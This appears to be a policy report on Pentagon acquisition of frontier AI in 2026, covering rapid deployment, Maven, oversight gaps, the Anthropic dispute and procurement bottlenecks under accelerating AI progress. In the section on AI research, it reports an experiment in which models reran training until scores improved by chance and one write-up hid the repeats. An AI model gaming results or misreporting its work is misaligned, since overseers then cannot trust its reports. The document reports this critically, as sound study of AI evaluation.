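In 2026 the Pentagon set out to put frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available, into use almost as soon as companies released them. An aircraft engine that passes its tests stays the same until somebody modifies it, but a frontier model may change every few months, and the company that makes it usually decides when. The models spread very quickly, but outsiders can find out much more about how many people use them than about how often they are wrong.

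### How a model differs from a weapon

A model can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. For example, software trained to spot tanks in summer photographs may miss more of them in January, because tanks under snow look different from the ones it learned from. Engineers call this decline "drift". The supplier can also replace the model with a new version that is better on average but worse at the one job a unit relies on. In both cases, the old test results are no longer a good guide to how well the model works.

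Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that most of the AI the Pentagon fielded in earlier years did one task and did not change. A generative model does many tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence of how well it will do another. For example, it may summarise intelligence reports well and still invent a map coordinate.

Data also matter more for AI than for ordinary software. A military that owns a model but lacks rights to its training data, or a record of where the data came from, may be unable to retrain the model when it drifts. Lugo and Davis (2026) therefore argue in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that buyers should negotiate over data as carefully as over code.

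Agencies often don't own the AI they use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, with four of those purchases at the Pentagon. Officials described buying AI as a service, with the supplier providing outputs on an ongoing basis. This makes it easier to stay current because the supplier updates the model, but the supplier also keeps control of the model and can set conditions on its use. In some cases, companies offered agencies AI tools before anyone had written a requirement, whereas the requirement for the Sentinel missile came first.

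### Thirty days from release to use

In a six-page AI strategy memo issued on January 9, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to set up a delivery schedule with suppliers so that the Pentagon can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The Pentagon does not have to deploy every new model that quickly, but a supplier that cannot keep to the schedule will probably lose business.

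Hegseth argues that out-of-date models are dangerous too. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. The memo contains no estimate of either risk.

It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, security approval and contracting. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he calls such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a point, since one set of surveillance equipment sat in Afghanistan for three months while officials accredited it. But the board can probably waive many of the rules on testing a rented AI model, because most of them are Pentagon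 policy and the law that requires independent operational testing was written for major weapons.

Two other clauses concern suppliers. Programs must use designs that let another company replace a component without the main contractor's help, which would make it much easier to swap an old model for a new one. Contracts for AI services must also include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so that a supplier cannot forbid any use the law allows.

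President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on June 5 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures. It also requires them to test AI and make sure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

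Under the memorandum, no company may have the power, without the government's knowledge and approval, to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. If a company repeatedly violates the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule on modifications could help testers as well as commanders, because it gives the government a chance to examine an update before it reaches users.

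Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum requires new models within a month but gives no office responsibility for assurance and provides no money for it. The criticism is largely fair, because the memorandum does not name anyone to test each new model before troops use it. However, the one-month target comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text. The memorandum also assigns some of the assurance work. It gave the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. Officials also had to plan an AI test range, if Congress paid for it.

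### More users and more suppliers

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video and satellite images. Commanders now use it through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence and choose targets. In May 2025, the head of the agency that ran part of the program counted more than 20,000 active users. By September 2026 there were more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps began a wider licence on October 1 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

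The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This consolidation should save money and make information easier to share. But one bad update could also affect many headquarters at once, and the Pentagon would find it harder to leave Palantir.

General-purpose chatbots spread even faster. Graham (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, had more than 2 million users in one week. The Pentagon has about three million military and civilian personnel.

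The January strategy explicitly treats usage as a measure of success and says the Pentagon will base future funding mainly on "usage and mission impact metrics". Measuring mission impact is important because a count of users does not show whether a tool improves decisions or helps people make bad ones faster. People may open a chatbot every day because it is convenient or because their commander told them to.

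Kane and Chaudhry report that during the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, inside Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Buying commercial AI had clearly brought it into combat far sooner than a major program would have.

On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers it allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having several suppliers reduces the risk that a single company can hold up the military, but it requires much more testing. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 models a year, one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not expand its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match, and the independent test office had already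 lost most of its civilian posts.

The strategy also set up seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms, AI agents for battle management and agents for office work. Their users were supposed to give first demonstrations within six months, by early July. In May, a senior official, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that a reorganization was helping his office "move much more quickly". But Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

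Some of the projects may have made progress that was not publicly reported. The strategy requires monthly reports to the deputy defence secretary, not to the public. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, was plainly working. But if the point was to show that waiving rules produces useful technology faster, outsiders cannot check this without public results.

### What outsiders know about errors

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson. She wrote that soldiers in an Army corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The figures measure Maven's image recognition, which has had more than two years to improve, not the language models the Pentagon added later.

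For language models, Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now well out of date, and the questions had nothing to do with choosing targets, so the results are a poor estimate of how often Maven is wrong. They are still a good reason to test a model before relying on it.

The figures from the Iran campaign cover targets and strikes but not mistakes. To judge the system, an investigator would need to know how many of its suggestions analysts rejected, how many strikes hit the wrong place, and whether the AI or something else, such as outdated intelligence, caused the errors. The investigator would also need the error rate of people doing the same work without AI, because a system that makes mistakes could still be an improvement.

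Human review is the usual safeguard, but it takes time. If ten teams work around the clock on 1,000 targets a day, they have about 14 minutes for each one. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the book *Project Maven* puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets a day, which would leave the same teams less than three minutes per target. People under pressure tend to defer to a machine, which researchers call automation bias, and a fluent answer with exact coordinates makes this more likely.

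The Pentagon has good reason to keep some of this information secret, since an enemy who knew that Maven misses tanks in snow could attack in winter. But the Pentagon could still give error rates to cleared testers and congressional committees, and publish how many errors it investigated without revealing their causes.

### Seven empty posts

The Pentagon calls its efforts to make AI safe, lawful and trustworthy "Responsible AI." A central division writes guidance, and the armed services and agencies do most of the work of applying it. According to GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence*, published October 14, 2026, the Pentagon meant these efforts to speed up adoption, because troops will use a tool sooner if they trust it.

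*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished.

A council meant to help the services with shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said that during the gap they had run into problems the council might have helped solve. The council still has no charter and "is at risk of lapsing again", according to the GAO passages in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

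GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI project each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the results. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for Responsible AI. But nine of the ten had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to.

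In written answers, respondents described practical obstacles. An Air Force respondent said suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where the Pentagon does much of its most dangerous work.

The audit shows that the central office was weak before the Pentagon started buying much faster. An empty post does not prove that anyone fielded an unsafe system, though, and GAO acknowledges that ten projects cannot represent the Pentagon's 378 or more. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, so it cannot show what the 30-day policy did to oversight.

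The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. GAO lists both as open, with no completion date. It is hard to see how the Pentagon can fix the staffing problem if its officials do not expect to hire anyone. The Pentagon also agreed in April to start systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

The division's place in the organization may be a bigger problem than its size. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole AI office from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared the office would lose influence, while Mapes says the move helps the office work faster. The same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board, so one official now oversees both the office that promotes safeguards and the board that can waive them.

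### The software pathway and an imagined targeting program

Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, tested the rules on an imagined program to build "Targeting AI", which would combine camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The system would have to work near the front, with unreliable communications. They followed the program through the planning phase of the software pathway and checked whether its managers could find instructions in Pentagon guidance for handling five concerns.

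Guidance counted as explicit if it contained a direct instruction, assigned a role or set a trigger for a decision. It counted as partial if it was relevant but too vague for different offices to apply in the same way, and as absent if managers would have to work out what to do on their own.

| Concern | Rating | What the guidance provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | A required test strategy and detailed advice on testing AI | The AI advice sits outside the core rules, so an office may overlook it |
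| Data | Partial | Protection of data and early planning for data rights | Standards for the data's origin, labelling and versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Security checks throughout the program's life | A record linking each release to its data, model and code |
| Changes after fielding | Partial | Terms for monitoring, updates and returning to an earlier version | Triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
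| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability and limits of use | A required plan or review before development starts |

None of the five was missing overall. For comparison, Lugo and Davis took an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps and found the guidance generally good enough. The gaps therefore seem to come from the special demands of AI rather than from vague rules in general.

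A missing trigger could cause harm. Suppose a targeting model correctly identifies 92 percent of vehicles when it enters service but only 81 percent a year later. If the plan requires retraining or a return to the previous version below 88 percent, someone has to act. Without a threshold, officials have to argue about whether the decline is serious while the unit keeps using the model. A manager may also treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the tests.

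The rating for changes after fielding may be too favorable. Much of the useful guidance comes from a 2025 White House budget office memo on buying AI, but that memo exempts national security systems, which would almost certainly include a targeting program.

Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the software pathway, with required content on data, retraining triggers and human control. This would add documents to a pathway that reformers want to simplify. But program offices would no longer have to search more than a dozen documents for the rules, and a clear list of tests is easier to automate than a set of principles.

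Only one of the two researchers, who has experience in defence acquisition, assigned the ratings, so another expert might have scored some differently. They studied the written rules as of November 2025, before the new strategy, and did not examine how any real program behaved. Their findings apply less to office chatbots than to AI inside weapons.

### Anthropic's limits on use

Anthropic wanted its agreement with the Pentagon to provide a form of oversight. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems.

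Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI could enable mass surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, by combining scattered personal data, much of it legal to collect. Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should set the limits.

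Each side won in court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

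The dispute is about both whether a contract may forbid certain uses and whether the supplier should have the technical means to enforce the ban. The government's case is much stronger on the second question. A commander cannot plan an operation around a model that a company might switch off or alter, even if the company means well. But the same worry applies to any supplier that updates its own model, and the government could address it by running a fixed copy on its own computers and approving every change.

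A written limit with no off switch would threaten operations less and could have some value. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that it can rewrite without Congress, and NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days. A limit in a contract would stay in force until the contract ended, even if the policy changed. The supplier also knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do.

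But a company is an odd choice of overseer, because nobody elected it, it has its own commercial interests, and it may be unable to see how the military uses its product on a classified network. If each supplier wrote its own limits, troops would also have to remember different rules for each model. Congress could instead set limits that applied to every supplier and that no defence secretary could waive.

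Competition also weakens this kind of oversight. When the Pentagon had one supplier on its most secret networks, that supplier's refusal mattered. The Pentagon now has eight, so if one refuses, it can turn to another that accepts "any lawful use". Buying several models reduced its dependence on any one company, which was a sensible aim, but also reduced every company's power to object.

### Code that the Pentagon writes with AI

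The Pentagon can avoid some arguments with suppliers by building software itself. NSPM-11 lets agencies develop AI internally if security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and AI coding tools let a small team write programs it once would have had to buy.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, sets rules for programmers who use AI to write code. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that programmers remain "fully accountable" for AI-generated code. They must treat it as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security.

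Teams must also keep a record of the models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test the software. This would fill part of the gap in traceability that Lugo and Davis found. If a coding model turned out to introduce a particular flaw, officials could look up which programs it had helped write.

The Pentagon also bars programmers from putting non-public code or documents into AI services it has not approved. Officials want suppliers of approved services to guarantee by contract that they will not train public models on government data or prompts. Even when the Pentagon writes its own software, it depends on contract terms, because it usually rents the model that generates the code.

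Review could become the slowest step. If an AI tool writes 6,000 lines in an afternoon and a careful reviewer can check 300 lines an hour, the review takes 20 hours. The team can automate much of the review with tests, but the instruction still requires a person to approve the most dangerous changes. That person may also belong to the team that wants the software finished, a weakness the Navy's torpedo station at Newport shared.

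## Models of whether procurement could keep pace with an intelligence explosion

The Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their release. That is very fast by today's standards, but AI could improve much more quickly if it took over most AI research. Such an intelligence explosion has never happened, so the only way to estimate whether procurement could keep up is to model how research and purchasing work.

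### The case for a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers. They expect AI to reach that level within twenty years, and perhaps well within ten.

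Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability takes roughly a tenth as much computing power, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models on. This growth makes little difference to total research while AI does only a small part of it. But if people and AI each contributed 100 units of effort one year, then at these rates people would contribute 104 units the next year and AI would contribute 2,500.

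Extra research effort brings diminishing returns because researchers make the easy discoveries first and duplicate each other's work when many work at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard growth model in which the rate of progress is proportional to *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4), where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. To make progress ten times faster, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort then has to keep growing by 40 percent a year, because the remaining problems get harder. Over a decade, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600-fold.

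In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-millionfold over the decade. The model then predicts more than 300 years' worth of progress. The scenario does not require AI to keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate, which they consider about as likely as not.

Major American weapons programs have recently taken an average of 11 years. If technology advanced ten times faster, a program of that length would span 110 years of progress at the old pace. That would be like choosing a ship's equipment in 1916 and delivering the ship in 2026.

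### Experiments and other limits

The main objection is that research requires laboratories as well as thinking, and that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, so they assume that research effort must grow ten times more than their basic model requires. They also argue that AI could design better experiments and replace some with simulations, and that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

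A footnote in the paper, which credits the point to Phil Trammell, describes a less favourable model in which AI researchers run out of work they can do in parallel, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times faster by the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate, progress over the decade averages only about seven times the old pace, before allowing for problems getting harder. Even with such a large increase in effort, the conclusion depends heavily on which formula is right.

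Progress would also be uneven, fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time. A century's worth of progress on average would not necessarily include a century's worth in ship design, so a hull could remain useful while its software went out of date many times.

AI researchers have been divided on whether an intelligence explosion could happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60 percent chance of being broadly correct, similar to the results of earlier surveys since 2016. These answers predate today's models, and there is now direct evidence from inside an AI company.

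### Evidence from AI research

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index of test scores, the models improved 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

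The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

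Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

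On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. FutureSearch reports that Google lists its own thresholds for AI-accelerated research as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon.

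AI did much worse when it had to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and Sol's write-up omitted the repeats. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper did better but still fell short of the human method.

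*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

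These findings are compatible with METR's because METR measured what people and AI achieved together, while Epoch AI tested models working alone. A model that cannot find a good research idea may still save a researcher weeks of programming. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", so a failure in October 2026 is weak evidence about what models will be able to do a year later.

Even so, a doubling at one AI company is much less than a tenfold acceleration across all technology, and METR measured test scores, not progress in engines or explosives. But even a doubling matters to anyone buying AI. If the time between model generations falls from six months to three, a two-year purchase spans eight generations instead of four.

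### How one slow step limits a purchase

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that coding agents had made its researchers more than twice as productive, well short of eight times, because programming is only part of their job. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, but if programming takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant programming only doubles output.

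A purchase has the same kind of limit. If its steps happen one after another, the total time is

*T* = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ

where *t* is the time each step takes now and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Consider an invented 24-month purchase with 10 months of paperwork and contracting, 6 of development, 5 of testing and 3 of delivery. The table shows how many generations of AI would pass during the purchase if a new one arrived every six months, every three months, or every 18 days, which is ten times the six-month pace.

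| What becomes ten times faster | Months | Total | Generations (6 months) | Generations (3 months) | Generations (18 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 | 24 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Paperwork and contracting | 1 + 6 + 5 + 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Everything except testing | 1 + 0.6 + 5 + 0.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Everything | 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |

Even now, a generation of models may last less than six months. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to all users on July 9, 2026, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-5.6背后最恐怖的真相，AI已经开始自我进化了* (2026). By November the company had released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra. But not every release is a big advance, and a buyer can skip the small ones.

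If testing still takes five months, the purchase will take at least that long, however fast the other steps become. If AI progress accelerated tenfold, making every step of the purchase ten times faster would leave the buyer four generations behind, as it is now. Each AI generation would last 18 days, which is shorter than even the Pentagon's 30-day target. To finish within one generation, the whole purchase would have to become 40 times faster.

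These counts assume that the buyer chooses a model on the first day. If it instead waits until the contract is ready, 14 months pass between the choice and first use, however long the paperwork took. Cutting the paperwork from ten months to one would get the equipment to troops nine months sooner, which helps against an adversary, but the AI inside would be just as old when it arrived.

The sum also overstates the benefit of faster paperwork if engineers can work while officials write documents, as they often do on major programs. If paperwork and development start together, the purchase takes 18 months, because development finishes before the paperwork, which takes ten months. Making the paperwork ten times faster then saves four months instead of the nine that the sum implies.

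Rushing development can also backfire. Cutting it from 6 months to 0.6 saves 5.4 months. But if the rushed version fails its tests and the team has to start again, another round takes 5.6 months, more than the time saved.

Some delays are fixed by law. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Similarly, GAO has 100 days to decide a bid protest. AI might help its lawyers read the documents faster, but a losing company still needs time to prepare its case. During a tenfold acceleration, 100 days would bring nearly three years of progress at the old rate.

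### Different limits for software, drones and ships

Software faces the fewest physical limits, because copying a model costs almost nothing. The slow parts are testing the software, getting security approval and teaching people to use it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A simulator might run them in an afternoon. Live trials, at 30 a day, would take 100 days, or more than five generations during a tenfold acceleration. Simulation can therefore save a lot of time, but it tests only the conditions its designers thought to include.

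People also need time to learn what a new model does well and badly. If a new generation arrived every 18 days and required three days of training, crews would spend a sixth of their time in training. A sensible unit would skip most generations and switch only when the improvement was worth the disruption.

Cheap hardware also needs parts and factories. Ukrainian makers take about six weeks to deliver a drone they have not yet built. At ten times the old pace, more than a year's worth of progress would happen in that time. That might be tolerable if engineers could update the software after delivery. A shortage of factories would be harder to fix. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that high-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, not counting permits. Their fastest example is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. More than eight years' worth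 of progress would happen in that time, so a factory built for one design could be out of date before it opened.

Large platforms such as ships and bombers have the longest minimum timelines. Suppose a 132-month program consists of 60 months of design and paperwork, which AI makes ten times faster, and 72 months of construction, live trials and crew training, which become 1.5 times faster. The program would take 54 months, but if technology advanced at ten times the old pace, it would make 45 years' worth of progress in that time.

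These limits might not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to build factories that make more robots, which they call an industrial explosion. In one of their examples, the number of automated factories doubles roughly every two and a half years, though they think growth could eventually become much faster. The first robots would still have to come from existing factories.

An adversary would face the same physical limits, so the more important race would be in software and cheap hardware. The sides might still differ in how many factories they have, how quickly they issue building permits and how much testing they are willing to skip. The willingness to skip testing creates the strongest pressure on oversight, because a country can skip tests immediately but needs years to build more factories.

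### Ways to buy at that pace

The military can avoid negotiating a contract for every model by buying access to a service. In the 24-month example, it would spend ten months on paperwork only once and then receive each new model from the supplier. If a standard interface also cut development to 0.6 months and delivery to 0.3, an update would take 5.9 months, nearly all of it spent on testing.

The supplier then has more power over the customer, which is what the Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting about in court. The customer may also get only the company's second-best product. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A delay of a few months before release would matter more as progress speeds up. A military could ask for early access, which would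 also give its testers a head start.

Officials can approve a class of systems in advance, much as Ukraine approves drones before units order them. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) recommends a fast track for systems the government has already vetted, standard contract terms, approvals that one agency can reuse from another, and a clear line between low-risk and high-risk uses. Advance approval would suit an office assistant that can read only unclassified files and cannot send anything without a person's permission.

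Approving future models on the basis of past ones would be much riskier for a targeting system, because new abilities often appear in surprising ways as models grow. An approval could instead cover a particular task and set of permissions, and lapse if a new model failed a fixed set of tests or gained access to new tools. Officials would still need to revise the tests as models improved, since a test designed for one generation may not reveal what the next can do.

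Modular upgrades let a military replace the AI in a ship or aircraft while keeping the rest. This is probably the only way to keep a large platform's software current, because militaries can't replace ships and aircraft as fast as AI improves. Even if the platform was designed for such upgrades, engineers still have to test each new model with the old sensors and controls, so a module that is easy to install may still take a long time to approve.

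The military could reserve hardware capacity by paying companies to keep factories, materials or test ranges ready. Suppose an unused factory costs $50 million a year. Over ten years the government would pay $500 million to avoid waiting at least about ten months for a new factory. In a crisis that could be a bargain, as it was when Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine production before the trials finished. But machines in an idle factory go out of date, so it would be better to reserve flexible equipment that companies could use for civilian products in the meantime.

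Standing test teams would shorten testing, the step that limits every other plan. A permanent team could keep secure computers, simulators and test cases ready, and start work on the day a model arrived. If that cut testing from five months to one, the 5.9-month update would take 1.9 months. At today's pace, that is well within one model generation, but during a tenfold acceleration about three generations would pass in that time. The Pentagon has instead been cutting its operational test office.

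AI could do much of the testing, but Epoch AI's experiment suggests that it shouldn't evaluate its own work. Fable 5 described its repeated training runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and people had to check the results to find that the claimed improvement was mostly chance. A test team would need access to the raw results and some tests that neither the supplier nor its model had seen.

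None of these measures can keep a military at the frontier through a long tenfold acceleration. Together, they could make routine software updates fast enough at today's pace, or at twice that, without dropping independent tests. For large platforms, it would be more realistic to make the fastest-changing parts replaceable and accept that the rest will be old.

### Whether adoption matters more than buying speed

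Buying a model faster does little good if people cannot use it. Suppose one force gets a model in a month but needs a year to train its staff and reorganise their work, while another takes six months to buy it and three more to do the same. The second force starts using the model four months before the first.

Vaintrob, of the research organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that slow adoption of AI is dangerous for the US government. She blames complicated procurement, but also a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, disorganised data and incentives that punish officials for failed experiments. Faster buying would not fix these other problems. She also argues that a fixed delay does more harm as progress accelerates, because an agency that stays two years behind the private sector would fall further behind in ability.

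She favors gradual adoption over adopting everything as fast as possible, because it gives staff time to learn where the tools fail. An agency that waits too long may rush in during a crisis, when it has the least time for testing and security. She also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow. Such teams could help, but they would need security clearances, access to government data and managers willing to listen to them, so agencies would have to arrange most of this beforehand.

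Some of her evidence of a gap is now old. When she wrote in April 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Gallup has since found that federal and state workers have rapidly taken up AI tools, though they still lag behind leading private industries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also found faster adoption, but mostly at a few large agencies. The Pentagon was never typical, since it accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Its staff already use commercial chatbots widely, so access is no longer its main problem.

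The adoption argument is strongest for office work and analysis, where a slightly older model that people understand may be more useful than the latest one. It is weaker where a new model fixes a weakness that an enemy can exploit. If an enemy learns to hide vehicles from the current image-recognition software, training its users better will not help much, and the unit needs a new model quickly.

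### Slowing AI development

A different response is to slow AI development so that institutions do not have to move so fast. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully improve itself less than a year away. He expects the result to be catastrophic and argues that governments could stop the companies, or the companies could choose to stop. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called on the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa.

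In the bottleneck model, the number of AI generations that pass during a purchase is the length of the purchase divided by the time between generations. Halving the pace of AI development therefore reduces obsolescence as much as cutting a 24-month purchase to 12 months, without requiring anyone to skip tests. It would also give researchers more time to find out whether new models are safe, which faster procurement cannot do.

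A slowdown helps against an adversary only if the adversary slows down too. Companies face a similar problem. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI.

A binding agreement to slow AI progress would need a way to check that nobody was secretly training more advanced models. Governments might take years to negotiate one, so defence ministries cannot count on it. A slowdown would make their job easier, and the measures that would help in an intelligence explosion, such as permanent test teams and replaceable parts, would also be useful if progress slowed.

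## Tests of AI on procurement work

To make a whole purchase ten times faster, the military would have to hand software much of the work that contracting officers, testers and auditors do now, because any step still done at human speed would slow down the whole purchase. Some of that work is easy to check. If software leaves out a clause that the law requires, for example, a second program can catch the mistake in seconds. Other work rests on judgement, such as deciding whether one company's design is worth 20 percent more than another's, and a wrong choice there may go unnoticed for years.

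### What AI does in procurement offices

Most procurement tasks include some questions with a checkable answer and some without:

| Task | Use of AI by late 2026 | What people can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots | Whether a product exists and meets a specification | Whether the search missed a better supplier |
| Drafting | The same chatbots | Whether the required clauses are there | Whether the text describes what troops need |
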